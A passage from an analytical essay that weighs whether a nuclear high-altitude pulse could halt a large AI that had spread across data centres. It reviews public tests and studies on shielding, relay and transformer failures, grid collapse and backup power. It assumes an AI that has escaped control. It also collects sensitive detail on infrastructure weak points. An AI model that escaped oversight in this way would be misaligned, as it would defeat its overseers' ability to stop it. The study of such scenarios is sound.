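The table applies the CISA guidelines' rules of thumb for ordinary buildings to the benchmark peak of 50,000 volts per metre. Every 20 dB of shielding reduces the field tenfold. The last column shows the highest voltage the field inside could induce in a 1-centimetre conductor with no other shielding.

| Building | Shielding | Field inside (volts per metre) | Voltage across 1 cm |
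|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0 dB | 50,000 | 500 |
| Masonry | 5 dB | about 28,000 | 280 |
| Concrete, no windows | 10 dB | about 16,000 | 160 |
| Metal siding, no windows | 20 dB | 5,000 | 50 |
| All metal, no windows | 30 dB | about 1,600 | 16 |

Vermeer puts the shielding from a windowless building with metal siding at 20 dB. At the peak of a severe pulse, the field inside would be close to the 5,600 volts per metre that Vittitoe estimated for the open air in Honolulu in 1962. The server's case and rack would reduce it further.

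These figures are rough. A window can ruin the shielding of the wall around it, and an open loading door presumably does the same. The guidelines also chart how well individual building materials block radio waves, but the measurements are at 900 megahertz, well above the frequencies where E1 has most of its energy. The guidelines say that materials such as reinforced concrete also weaken the lower frequencies, but don't give a figure for each material. The shielding of a particular data centre would have to be measured on site.

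Ordinary product testing gives some idea of how much shielding is enough. Manufacturers routinely test the cables of electronic equipment with pulses that represent everyday electrical disturbances, rising in 5 nanoseconds and lasting about 50. E1 happens to produce a similar surge on a cable, rising in about 10 nanoseconds and lasting about 100. A typical test applies 500 volts to data cables and 1,000 volts to power cables, and the equipment must keep working throughout. The guidelines suggest that damage therefore begins at no less than about twice those levels. The EMP Commission found that the electronic devices in its injection tests, apart from the serial ports, did withstand the levels their makers had promised, and that they failed because E1 exceeded those levels.

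In a building with no shielding, the guidelines put the worst surge on an indoor cable at around 20,000 volts, or 40 times the test level for a data cable. Shielding of 30 dB would reduce that to about 630 volts, slightly above the test level but probably too low to cause damage. Shielding of 20 dB would leave 2,000 volts, which might well destroy a network port. An ordinary metal-clad data hall is thus close to the point where damage begins, at least in the worst case, and small differences in cabling could determine whether equipment is damaged.

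Most places would not experience the worst case. The guidelines also consider a field a fifth as strong, which would induce 4,000 volts on an indoor cable in an unshielded building. With 20 dB of shielding, that falls to 400 volts, less than the equipment withstood in testing before it left the factory. This is why the guidelines say that 10 to 20 dB of natural shielding will probably prevent problems from surges that start inside a building, but still recommend at least 30 dB for equipment that can't be down for more than a few minutes.

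### Cables, surge protectors and fibre

All these calculations assume that the cable is inside the shield. A metal wall gives little protection if a wire runs through it, because the wire picks up the surge outside and carries it in. The current in the wire then creates fields that other cables in the room pick up. A water pipe can do the same. The guidelines put the worst E1 surge on an overhead power line at about 300,000 volts. They advise builders to bring power and data cables in underground, because the soil reduces the surge more than tenfold. They also recommend bonding metal pipes and the outer layers of shielded cables to the metal wall, so that the current flows into the wall instead of into the room.

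A surge protector conducts almost no current at normal voltages, but when the voltage rises too far, it conducts strongly and diverts the surge away from the equipment. Most buildings with expensive electronics have surge protectors against lightning. E1 rises about a hundred times faster than the lightning surges they are designed for, so some of it gets past before they fully respond. The guidelines estimate that the voltage getting through may be three times the protector's rating.

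They work through an example for American mains power. They double the normal 120 volts to give a protector rated at 240, then multiply by three for the fast pulse:

120 volts × 2 × 3 = 720 volts.

That is still below the 1,000 volts in the ordinary test for power cables. By this estimate, even an ordinary surge protector could save the power supply behind it, if it was in good condition and could handle the size of the surge. But surge protectors wear out, and some give no warning when they stop working. Manufacturers also sell models designed for HEMP, which leave a larger margin.

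Replacing a copper network cable with a fibre-optic cable that contains no metal removes one of the main routes by which the pulse can reach a server, because the pulse can't induce a current in glass. The replacement doesn't protect the electronics at each end, which still need power from a copper cable.

Shielding, surge protection and fibre can together protect electronics well. CenterPoint Energy, a utility in Houston, developed a shielded cabinet of electronics for controlling a substation, with fibre links to the equipment outside. EPRI found that it withstood both simulated pulses of 50,000 volts per metre and injection tests. Its electronics are simpler than an AI server's, but the results are good evidence that modern digital equipment can survive the benchmark pulse if the installation is designed for it.

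### Protection standards and commercial data centres

The CISA guidelines sort protection into four levels according to how long an organisation can tolerate an outage. The two lower levels rely mostly on surge protectors, fibre and spare equipment kept unplugged. Level 3, for facilities that can stop for only a few minutes, follows the IEC's civilian standards and calls for at least 30 dB of shielding. The guidelines list data centres among the things to shield at this level. Level 4, for facilities that can stop for only seconds, follows the American military standard and calls for at least 80 dB.

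A shield of 80 dB reduces the field ten-thousandfold, from 50,000 volts per metre to 5. WBDG, an American building guide with advice on military facilities, describes how to build one. Builders commonly weld steel plates into a closed shell with continuous seams, because even a pinhole lets some radiation through. Doors have metal contacts around the edge and are often installed in pairs, so that one can stay closed while someone walks through the other. Filters stop surges on power lines. Air and fibre pass through metal tubes that are narrow and long enough to block the waves.

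By these standards, a metal-clad building with 20 dB of shielding would let in about three times the field that Level 3 allows and a thousand times the field that Level 4 allows. CISA estimates that many sites could reach Level 3 for far less than 1% of the cost of the protected system, and that Level 4 adds 1% to 5% to the cost of a new system if designers include it from the start.

Uptime Institute's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers*, from an organisation that certifies and advises data centres, reports that many operators have overlooked the pulse in their risk assessments and have taken no protective measures against it. This supports premise 1 to some extent, because it means the typical site is unlikely to meet a HEMP standard. But some operators may have protected their sites, and there seems to be no public count of how many sites running large AI models are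 protected. Even an operator who has never considered the pulse may have windowless metal walls, fibre links, steel racks and surge protectors against lightning. Vermeer, who expects such sites to be well shielded, cites no measurement of an actual data centre.

### What only a real pulse could settle

Vermeer saw no practical way to learn what a pulse would do without setting one off. The tests support his view when it comes to total damage. Nobody can predict how many of the world's servers would fail, because that depends on cable lengths, earthing, open doors and worn-out surge protectors in thousands of buildings. Even in the EMP Commission's simulator, where engineers controlled the field, the effects differed between neighbouring ports on the same device.

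He is too pessimistic about individual machines and buildings. Engineers could put an AI server in a pulse simulator, inject surges into its power and network cables and record which parts failed. They could measure the shielding of a data hall with radio equipment. EPRI already does this kind of work for electrical substations. It measures how well the control building keeps the field out, models the surge that would reach each device and compares it with the surge that broke the device in the laboratory. A similar study of a data centre would not require a nuclear explosion. Its margin of error would be wide, but it could show whether a pulse would probably destroy a few network cards or a hall full of accelerators.

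The evidence so far supports "halt" in premise 1 better than "break". A severe pulse would probably crash or disconnect many computers in lightly constructed buildings and damage some of them. None of these tests shows a pulse destroying the processors of modern servers in a windowless, metal-clad building. A large AI would most likely run on such servers, so a government that relied on premise 1 would be depending on the pulse where its effect is least certain.

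## How badly the power grid would be damaged

Servers that survive the pulse still need electricity. Premise 2 is that a pulse would cut off the AI's power and network links, and the evidence on power is better than the evidence on chips. The main parties to the debate over HEMP and the American grid agree that one burst could black out several states, but disagree about whether the blackout would spread much further and whether it would last days or years.

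Power stations generate electricity, transmission lines carry it over long distances at high voltage, and distribution lines deliver it to streets and buildings. The lines meet at substations, where transformers change the voltage and circuit breakers can disconnect a line. The mainland United States has three largely separate grids, called interconnections, in the east, the west and Texas. A failure can spread quickly within an interconnection, but not easily from one to another.

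### How E1 disables protective relays

A protective relay monitors a power line from inside a substation building, and cables connect it to the sensors and breakers outside. *Protection of High Voltage Power Substation Control Electronics from HEMP and IEMI* (In Compliance Magazine) gives the example of a line touching a tree. The voltage drops, the current jumps, and the relay automatically signals a breaker to disconnect the line before anything burns out. Most of the control cables inside these buildings have no shielding, so E1 can induce a surge that enters the relay through its terminals.

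As with servers, the cables are a bigger danger than the field itself. Rooney, Bollen and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Protective Relays and Power Generation Control Systems to HEMP*, tested three relay models for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Two did not react to fields of 74,000 to 90,000 volts per metre, well above the benchmark, and the display froze on one of two samples of the third. They then injected surges into the wires, at levels based on the American military standard, and all three models suffered damage or upsets that did not clear by themselves. With simple surge diverters at the bottom of the equipment rack and no shielding, two of the models withstood the strongest surges unharmed. The third still failed, but only at more than five times the level at which it had failed before.

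The surge could also trip a relay and so disconnect a healthy line. Rooney and colleagues found this unlikely, at least for the relay model they checked. Because that relay filters out very short signals, a current nearly three times its trip setting had to last more than four milliseconds to trip it. E1 is thousands of times shorter. A surge too weak to damage such a relay would therefore probably have no effect on it. A stronger one might disable the relay but leave the line connected and carrying power. The relay then could not disconnect the line at the next fault, which might come within seconds because E3 follows E1.

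### How E3 leads to voltage collapse

E3 acts on the transmission lines. The field produces a voltage along the line, and the voltage drives a current down through the earthed transformer at one end, through the ground and back up through the transformer at the other. In the earlier example, a field of 20 volts per kilometre produced 2,000 volts along a 100-kilometre line. If the whole loop had a resistance of 5 ohms, an illustrative figure, the current would be

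2,000 volts ÷ 5 ohms = 400 amperes.

This current changes so slowly that it is practically a direct current, but the transformers are built for alternating current. A transformer's iron core carries a magnetic field that reverses direction many times a second. The direct current strengthens that field in one direction, so during part of each cycle the core saturates, meaning it reaches the limit of the magnetism it can hold. The transformer then draws large bursts of extra current, and the magnetic field spills into the surrounding metal and heats it.

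Saturated transformers also use up reactive power, the part of the electricity that flows back and forth to build up magnetic fields and does no useful work. A grid needs enough of it in the right places to hold up its voltage, so the voltage falls when many transformers saturate together. Delivering the same amount of power then takes more current, which uses up still more reactive power along the lines and lowers the voltage further. If generators and other equipment cannot supply the shortfall, the voltage collapses and the region loses power.

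Protective equipment can make this worse. Saturated transformers distort the current, which can cause relays to operate incorrectly. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (2024), a study of solar storms, lists such relay errors, along with overheating of the capacitor banks that supply reactive power. It warns that automatic disconnections meant to prevent damage may themselves destabilise the grid and complicate the restart.

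The damage would depend heavily on location. *Brace for Impact* (2025), a review of how operators handled the recent peak in solar activity, notes that currents are larger near long lines and where the ground conducts poorly. Slashdot's *Where a Massive Solar Storm Could Take Down the US Power Grid* (September 2026) relayed a CNN report on a study in *AGU Advances*. The study found a widespread potential for grid failure along the American East Coast in a once-in-250-years storm.

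The storm that collapsed Quebec's grid in 1989 produced an estimated peak field of about 2 volts per kilometre. Published estimates of E3 fields are more than ten times higher, though these fields last for a much shorter time. A regional voltage collapse is therefore the least disputed effect of a pulse on the grid.

### The 2019 EPRI study

EPRI began a three-year study of the pulse in 2016, with Randy Horton as its manager. Sixty-three utilities took part (Horton 2019, *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research*). The study compared the surge that computer models predicted at each relay with the surge at which relays failed in the laboratory. The models used fields from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

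In the tests, relays withstood the field better than the engineers had expected. But they failed at lower injected voltages than expected, and the modelled cables picked up more voltage than expected. Of the substation buildings the team measured, one with metal on all six sides kept the field out best and protected its relays adequately.

EPRI considered a single burst and only the transmission system. It used two strengths of E1, with peaks of 25,000 and 50,000 volts per metre. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* gives the main results:

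| Part of the pulse | EPRI's estimate for the transmission system |
|---|---|
| E1, nominal case | Relays damaged or disrupted at about 5% of line terminals, the ends of lines where they enter substations |
| E1, stronger case | The same at about 15% of line terminals |
| E2 | No damage expected |
| E3 | A blackout across several states possible, but no immediate, widespread damage to transformers |

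EPRI's study did not support the idea of a nationwide blackout lasting for years. EPRI thought E1 alone was unlikely to immediately black out a whole interconnection. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* reports that EPRI called this finding inconclusive because EPRI did not know how damaged relays would behave or what would happen to generator controls.

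EPRI expected the grid to recover about as fast as after other large blackouts, provided that utilities had installed protection against E1. In 2019, it was only starting trials of that protection, at a little over a dozen substations, so its estimate assumed a better-protected grid than the one utilities were running. EPRI was less reassuring two years later, in *Assessment and Mitigation of High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Impacts on Distribution Systems*. It said its earlier research had shown that a regional voltage collapse "with impeded system recovery" was possible when all three parts of the pulse acted together.

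### Disagreements about physics

The US Air Force's Electromagnetic Defense Task Force published a long and hostile review of the EPRI study in OTH Journal, and recommended that nobody base policy on the study's conclusions. The task force raised several kinds of objections, some of which would be much easier to settle than others.

The task force points out that tests for the EMP Commission found serious upsets and some damage in relays from about 3,000 to 5,000 volts, while EPRI found malfunctions at 15,000 to 80,000. If the lower figures are typical, EPRI may have badly underestimated the number of failures. However, the Commission's results date from 2003 and EPRI did not disclose which relays it tested, so the two teams may have tested different equipment. They may also have defined failure differently.

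It also matters where engineers measure the voltage. Sandia National Laboratories' *HEMP Testing of Substation Yard Circuit Breaker Control and Protective Relay Circuits* (2020) describes tests that injected a pulse into the middle of a typical yard cable. The relay sat in its cabinet at the end of the cable, connected to a battery and a simulated breaker. Nothing broke or misbehaved below 180,000 volts, because the surge weakened greatly on its way to the relay. That figure is for the cable, not the relay's terminals, so it cannot be compared directly with the others. The tests covered two relays, both from Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, whose staff co-wrote the report. Still, they suggest that injecting a surge straight into a relay exaggerates its vulnerability unless engineers have worked out how much of the surge would reach it.

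The other disputed number is the peak strength of E3. EPRI used a Los Alamos field of about 35 volts per kilometre. The EMP Commission recommended 85, based on measurements from two of the Soviet tests in 1962. It described this figure as realistic but not the worst case. The task force prefers the Commission's figure because it is based on real explosions, and objects that Los Alamos had not published its calculation. But a field measured in Kazakhstan can't be applied directly to Ohio, because the field also depends on how well the local ground conducts electricity.

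The American government has since published lower figures than the Commission's. In January 2021, the Department of Energy set benchmarks for the longer-lasting part of E3 at 25 volts per kilometre for existing threats and 50 for possible future ones. It later published guidance for infrastructure companies on how to apply them (Department of Energy, 2023).

EPRI reran its transformer calculations with these benchmarks in *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022). A transformer takes time to heat up. Under a steady current, the temperature of its hottest part rises roughly as

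rise = final rise × (1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where t is the time since the current began and τ measures how slowly the part warms. Suppose a current would eventually heat a part by 200°C, and τ is five minutes. After two minutes, the rise is only about 66°C. EPRI assumed that the oil around the part starts at 80°C, so the part reaches 146°C instead of 280°C. EPRI's limits for structural parts ran from 160°C to 200°C, depending on the transformer's condition, so this one would survive. E3 fades within minutes, which is the main reason EPRI expects few failures. In EPRI Journal (2017), it argued that earlier research had not accounted properly for both the size and the duration of the currents.

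EPRI ran the calculation for tens of thousands of transformers. It did not know each transformer's design, so it tried 89 designs on every one and kept the hottest result. It also assumed the grid stayed up throughout, which prolongs the heating. In the worst of eleven cases, the Los Alamos field put 49 transformers at risk. A single design accounted for more than half of them, and without that design the worst case was 21. Under the official benchmark, at most one transformer was at risk at 25 volts per kilometre and at most eight at 50.

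The weaker Los Alamos field did more harm than the benchmark with the higher peak because it covered a larger area and changed direction over time. The dispute over 35 and 85 volts per kilometre therefore matters less than it seems, since the peak alone is a poor guide to damage. EPRI did not model the Commission's 85 volts per kilometre, so its study does not refute the task force. Under the fields it did model, EPRI found that the number of transformers at risk stayed far below the hundreds.

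The task force replies that nobody has tested large transformers at the full strength of the pulse, and that they could also fail without overheating, since the currents might damage the insulation or put mechanical force on the windings. A full test programme is unlikely soon. Sandia National Laboratories judged direct testing too expensive because transformers are costly and vary so much, and proposed testing small samples of material instead.

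The task force also doubts that the grid would protect itself. Some utility engineers expect a voltage collapse to make breakers open and disconnect the transformers before they overheat. But a breaker normally interrupts an alternating current as it passes through zero, and a large direct current added to it can keep it from reaching zero. The task force adds that relays already damaged by E1 might never signal the breakers to open. EPRI has not tested this combination. Whether the breakers would disconnect the transformers probably affects the length of a blackout more than the exact peak of E3 does.

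### Disagreements about scenarios and scope

Much of the rest of the dispute is about assumptions. The task force complains that EPRI had access to harsher military scenarios but chose milder ones, and that it considered only one burst. It is particularly scornful of how EPRI tested for voltage collapse with the new Los Alamos field. EPRI ran only two cases, which it picked because an earlier study had found collapse unlikely in them. EPRI explained that it was short of time, and that a collapse in either case would show the new field to be more severe than the old one. This is a sensible way to compare the two fields, but we can learn little from it about how far a blackout might spread.

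Which scenario to assume depends on the purpose, so no experiment can settle the choice. Because the task force wants to protect the country, it considers an analysis cautious only if it assumes something close to the worst attack. Someone relying on a pulse to stop an AI needs to know the least damage the pulse would do, and EPRI's milder results are the better guide to that. The harsher results belong under premise 4, where the cautious assumption is that people would lose a great deal. A supporter of the proposal can't assume the task force's blackout when arguing that a pulse would stop the AI, then switch to EPRI's milder one when estimating the harm to people.

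The objection about scope is harder to answer. EPRI left out power stations, distribution lines and the communication systems that operators depend on. The task force thinks some of these are more delicate than relays, and the little available evidence partly supports this. Rooney and colleagues tested one power-station controller, which failed at currents between a third and a tenth of what the military standard requires equipment to withstand. EPRI's own preliminary work suggested that E1 could cause widespread damage or disruption to electronics and insulation on distribution systems.

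EPRI acknowledged from the start that it had studied only transmission. Horton told EPRI Journal that "we don't want people to conclude that EPRI has solved the HEMP problem" and that EPRI planned to study power stations next. The headline about no nationwide blackout was still broader than the research behind it.

Cascading failure is the last big omission. In EPRI's model, the Eastern Interconnection lost 27,870 megawatts of demand, about 40% of the 70,000 megawatts that the task force says were lost in the August 2003 blackout. That blackout began when overgrown trees touched power lines, and it left about 50 million people without electricity. The task force does not find it credible that thousands of simultaneous relay failures would do less harm than a few trees.

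The comparison with 2003 is not quite fair, because the lines then disconnected one after another, each loss overloading the next line, while a dead relay may leave its line connected. EPRI ran one simulation in which E1 affected about 21,500 line terminals, and assumed that 1% of them, or 215, disconnected at once. The simulated grid stayed stable. EPRI did not explain why it chose 1%, according to the task force, and conceded that a single run proved little. The finding that a relay ignores short pulses makes a low percentage more believable, but it comes from one relay model and does not show what a damaged relay does.

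Both sides have interests in the outcome. The utilities fund EPRI, and they would have to pay for new protection or persuade regulators to let them charge customers for it. Their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, prepared talking points titled *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security* before EPRI released the study. The task force's contributors included people who protect military systems and power grids for a living, and its members complained that they had lost momentum with industry partners because of EPRI's report. These interests help explain why each side favors assumptions that support its own conclusions, though they don't show that either side is wrong.

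### What the grid models add

Sandia, Los Alamos and their partners are building a simulation to estimate how damage to single components, such as relays, would affect a whole grid. It first disables components at random, according to their odds of failure, and then models how the rest of the grid responds. *Modeling Framework for Bulk Electric Grid Impacts from HEMP E1 and E3* describes the method and warns that combining the strongest E1 with the strongest E3 is very pessimistic, because the same event does not maximise both. The demonstration used an invented grid, and Sandia said that significant work remained before anyone could draw realistic conclusions.

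Estimates of grid damage are weakest on how likely each component is to fail. *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (Das, Guttromson and Catanach, 2024) explains that laboratories often test only one or a few samples of a component because testing is expensive. Its method therefore starts with an expert's estimate and adjusts it as test results arrive. The paper's example is the trip coil, which opens a breaker. The expert put the chance of failure at 1% at 25,000 volts and 95% at 175,000. Elsewhere in the paper, the expert's figures are 1% at 30,000 volts and 99% at 60,000, which would make failure far more likely at the middle voltages. Das and colleagues then add the results for 12 identical coils from Sandia's earlier tests. Their model counts a coil as failed once its insulation ruptures, although the coils in those tests still worked. They write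 that the extent of the American grid's vulnerability is "not well known", much as Rooney and colleagues did four years earlier.

May, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Analyzing Effects of HEMP Simulation on Synthetic Power Grids*, ran 762 simulations on an artificial grid that resembles the one in Texas. In each simulation, they removed lines five at a time until the software could no longer find a workable flow of power. This took about 650 lines on average, or a tenth of the total, though the number varied a lot between simulations. The damage pattern they used was a placeholder until a better one was ready, and the simulations left out E3.

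A rough calculation connects this result to EPRI's. Each line has two terminals. If E1 disables 5% of terminals at random, the share of lines with at least one disabled terminal is

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, or about 10%.

If relays are disabled at 15% of terminals, about 28% of lines are affected. So if every disabled relay disconnected its line, even EPRI's nominal case would bring the artificial Texas grid to its limit, and the stronger case would take it far past. If only one in a hundred did, E1 alone would barely disturb the grid. The calculation assumes that failures are spread evenly, which they would not be, but it shows that EPRI and the task force could agree on the number of disabled relays and still predict very different blackouts. A laboratory can test how a disabled relay behaves at a tiny fraction of the cost of testing large transformers.

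### How large a blackout, and for how long

The public evidence is compatible with a wide range of outcomes, though not with all of them equally.

| Blackout | What would have to happen | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Several states, for hours to days | E3 collapses the voltage, but most relays, power stations and communications still work | Well. Quebec's collapse in 1989 and EPRI's models both point this way |
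| Several states or most of an interconnection, for days to weeks | Broken relays and controls spread the failure or slow the restart | Plausible. The damage has appeared in laboratories, but nobody has tested the recovery |
| Parts of a region, for months | Dozens of large transformers fail, or many power stations lose their controls | Possible. EPRI's worst case put 49 transformers at risk, and power stations have had little study |
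| The whole country, for months to years | Hundreds of transformers fail, or power stations fail across all three interconnections | Weakly. EPRI's results count against the first, and there is too little research on the second to exclude it |

Quebec had most of its power back in about nine hours, and most customers in the 2003 blackout had theirs within two days. Those are reasonable lower limits for a large collapse, because the operators in both cases had working relays, telephones and control rooms, and after a pulse some operators would not. To restart a dead grid, operators bring up one power station at a time and reconnect lines and customers in small steps, and they need relays they can trust at each step. The task force notes that replacing a relay takes a spare, an engineer who can program it, and a vehicle with fuel. EPRI recommends keeping spare relays for the same reason. If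 thousands of relays had to be replaced, a restart could well take weeks, but that is a judgement about logistics and not a modelled result.

Large transformers take much longer to replace, because manufacturers build them to order and the wait can exceed a year. Losing a few dozen would not necessarily keep a region dark, since grids have spare capacity and operators can often route power around the failed transformers, but EPRI did not study whether it would. Anyone who expects a blackout lasting years is therefore assuming either far more transformer failures than EPRI predicts or widespread damage to power stations.

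Premise 2 is well supported if it means that a pulse could interrupt power to a large region, but much less so if it means that the power would stay off. The best-supported blackout lasts hours to days, which is short enough for backup generators to make a large difference. Nearly all of the detailed modelling concerns the United States. Other countries have different ground, line lengths and ways of earthing transformers, so an estimate for Ohio is of little use for predicting the damage in Singapore or Ireland. An AI that had spread around the world could be running in all three.

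## Whether data centres and fibre links would keep running

Operators design data centres to keep running when the grid fails, and a well-prepared site stores enough fuel to last hours to days. Premise 2 therefore depends mostly on whether the pulse damages the backup equipment or keeps the grid down until the fuel runs out. An AI that works across several sites also needs the network between them.

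### From batteries to fuel deliveries

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between the grid and the servers. When the grid voltage drops too far, the UPS switches the servers to batteries within a fraction of a second. The batteries have to last only until a backup generator starts, which in practice means minutes, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid. Some sites instead use a spinning flywheel, whose momentum keeps the power flowing until a clutch connects a diesel engine.

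A data centre's cooling has less protection from a power failure than its servers. *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (Zheng, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 100-megawatt data centre in which the cooling motors used about a fifth of the power. When the grid failed, batteries supplied the servers and the fans that move air through the server room. The chillers, which make the cold water, ran directly from the grid, so they stopped until the voltage came back. This is harmless during a fault lasting a fraction of a second, but in a blackout the generators have to restart the chillers before the servers overheat.

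Fuel limits how long backup generators can run. CISA (2023) suggests that critical sites store three days of fuel as a basic measure and seven days for more resilience, though local conditions may call for more or less. These figures are recommendations and don't show how much fuel data centres actually hold. The EMP Commission found that telephone network sites typically had between 4 and 72 hours of backup power. It also visited a railway control centre in Florida that stored enough fuel for 25 to 30 days because the company worried about hurricanes and terrorism.

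Beyond the stored fuel, a site depends on deliveries, and a large data centre needs a lot of them. A big diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site running entirely on diesel would use about

100,000 kilowatts × 24 hours × 0.25 litres = 600,000 litres a day.

For one site, that is 20 road tankers a day, each carrying 30,000 litres. The blackout would also disrupt the fuel supply. Former pipeline staff told the EMP Commission that operators would have to shut down an oil pipeline if the pulse disabled its control system, and refinery managers said much the same about refineries. Tankers could still drive in from outside the region, but hospitals and water companies would want the same diesel. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, emergency communications failed when their generators ran out of fuel.

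### What happened in Virginia

Data centres switch to backup power very readily. This has happened several times in northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a transmission line there. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. During each fault, the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

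About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid. DCD's *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that 60 data centres were involved. The utility had not disconnected any of them. NERC found that many had a control that counts voltage dips and typically switches the site to backup power after three in a minute. The site then stays on backup until someone switches it back manually. Most of the demand dropped off at the third dip, about 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

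A larger event followed two years later on the grid that PJM runs across much of the eastern United States. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), written for PJM, reports that a wire pulled loose from its fitting and almost 3,000 megawatts of data-centre demand switched to backup. The sudden drop in demand raised the grid voltage, which caused more data centres to disconnect. PJM put the total at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of the demand on its system at the time. According to preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility, the data centres were back on the grid within 30 minutes.

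Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs the operating committee of the grid operator PJM, criticised the data centres for "disconnecting too early", since the protective equipment had cleared the fault correctly. NERC expects to have rules in 2027 that require large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances.

These investigations dealt with the grid and do not establish that every server stayed up. They do show that one loose wire can make gigawatts of computing switch to backup power at once. A pulse that only brought down the grid would trigger a routine that these sites already carry out during minor faults.

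A real pulse would do more damage than the fault in Virginia, which was on the grid and left the backup equipment unharmed. The telephones worked, and the data centres had a working grid to return to. A pulse would strike the generators, chillers and UPS at the same moment as the power lines, and E1 is much too fast for a UPS to avoid. The UPS that Zheng and colleagues simulated switches to batteries only after 20 milliseconds of low voltage, while an E1 surge on a cable lasts about a ten-thousandth of a millisecond.

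The simulated UPS also has an "eco" mode for normal operation, in which grid power bypasses its converters and goes straight to the servers. A surge on that path would reach the building's surge protection, if any, and then the servers' own power supplies. At sites that run in this mode, the UPS is therefore only a partial barrier between the grid and the servers.

E3 is slow enough for a UPS to respond to, so many data centres would probably switch to backup power as the grid voltage sagged, before the grid collapsed. The drop in demand might delay the collapse, since utilities sometimes disconnect customers to hold up a falling voltage. It might also cause a voltage swing like the one in 2026.

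### What the pulse might do to the backup equipment

The Florida railway control centre is the closest thing to a data centre in the EMP Commission's report. Its buildings had computers, diesel generators and large UPS systems, and some needed chilled water for the computers. The Commission had tested similar computers, so it could estimate that these would start to malfunction at 4,000 to 8,000 volts per metre. It had no data on the generators, UPS systems or chilled-water systems, none of which had specific protection against a pulse.

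Laboratories have since tested some of the parts, mostly with power stations and substations in mind.

| Equipment | Its job in a blackout | Public HEMP tests |
|---|---|---|
| Generator controls | Start the engine and keep its speed and voltage steady | One power-station controller, which failed well below the military standard. Apparently no complete data-centre generator |
| Battery converters | Turn direct current from the batteries into alternating current for the servers | Apparently none |
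| Cooling | Carry heat away from the servers | Motor starters, which switch power to motors. Apparently no complete chiller |
| Switchgear | Disconnect the grid and connect the generators | Circuit breakers and the coils that open them. Apparently not the electronics that control the changeover |

A diesel engine is mostly mechanical, so its electronic controls are the likelier weak point. *Vulnerability Studies Under EMP* describes tests of two grid control devices, in which engineers injected pulses and calculated the stress on each port. Most ports would suffer damage at the harsher of two standard levels, while some would survive the milder one. A generator controller is a similar device with similar cables, though its housing and surge protection could change the result. The Soviet reports of diesel generators that failed some time after the explosion suggest that a generator might also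 start normally and break down later.

The EMP Commission was less worried about generators than these results might suggest. It thought many of them should have a hard-wired manual start, which would be adequate, and that filters and other protection for a newer generator with vulnerable electronics might cost less than $30,000. But a manual start would probably take longer than the batteries last, so the servers would go down and come back once someone had the generator running. That would be only an upset, though staff could also choose to leave the generator off.

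The evidence is thinnest for battery converters. They contain sensitive power electronics, and cables connect them to both the grid and the servers. *EMP-Hardened Photovoltaic Generators* (Nyffeler and Kaelin, 2016) considers solar panels as a local source of emergency power after a pulse, but only if the equipment is immune to it. Solar generators need converters much like those in a UPS, so the same condition applies to batteries.

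A data centre without cooling would have to shut down even if its servers worked and its fuel tanks were full. The closest public evidence on cooling comes from Bowman and colleagues, who also injected E1 pulses into power-station motor starters. Pumps and chillers in data centres often use motor starters too. Testing a starter helps show whether a pump could run again, but a modern chiller also has sensors and a control computer, and damage to any of these could keep it from restarting.

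Operators guard against breakdowns by installing spare machines. Suppose a site needs 10 generators and has 12, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing. The chance that at least 10 work is about 98%. In a pulse, the failures would not be independent, because generators with identical controllers and similar cables would receive similar surges. The controllers might all fail together, and spares would then help much less. If one controller survived, the others probably would too, so a site could keep nearly all of its generators or lose nearly all of them.

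### Gas plants and large batteries on the site

Some newer AI sites depend less on the grid than traditional data centres do, mainly because the grid cannot connect them fast enough. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a data centre typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the grid work can take 5 to 10 years. Grid operators have begun to favour developers who bring their own electricity. Since December 2025, Ireland's operator has required data centres above roughly 10 megawatts to provide generation on site or nearby. In January 2026, PJM published plans for a faster route for projects that bring their own power plants.

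A data centre with its own power plant may still depend on the grid. If the plant is a few kilometres away and delivers its electricity over public lines, it is no help when those lines are dead. Even a plant on the site has to be able to keep its frequency steady without the rest of the grid. This is harder for an AI site than for most factories, because thousands of accelerators can start and stop work together, causing changes in demand that Song and colleagues describe as rapid and correlated.

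Large batteries can absorb those swings and keep a site running while its gas plant restarts, but they cannot replace the plant during a blackout that lasts weeks. A battery that holds four hours of a site's full demand would last only 40 hours even if the site cut its demand to a tenth.

The gas normally arrives by pipeline, so the site relies on a supply it doesn't control instead of its own fuel tank. The EMP Commission's 2008 report is inconsistent about how reliable that supply would be after a pulse. Its electricity chapter describes gas-fired power stations as very vulnerable and predicts that the pulse would interrupt their fuel, but its gas chapter reports a consensus among pipeline operators that an immediate shutdown was highly unlikely. Pipelines can work mechanically without their electronic controls, and many of the compressors that move the gas also run on it.

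The gas chapter is more convincing about the first few days, since it draws on information from pipeline operators and explains why the gas would keep moving. But pressure would eventually fall without staff to adjust the valves by hand, and the Commission expected an electricity outage of more than a few days to affect the whole industry severely. The gas plant would also have to survive the pulse.

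### Fibre, amplifiers and undersea cables

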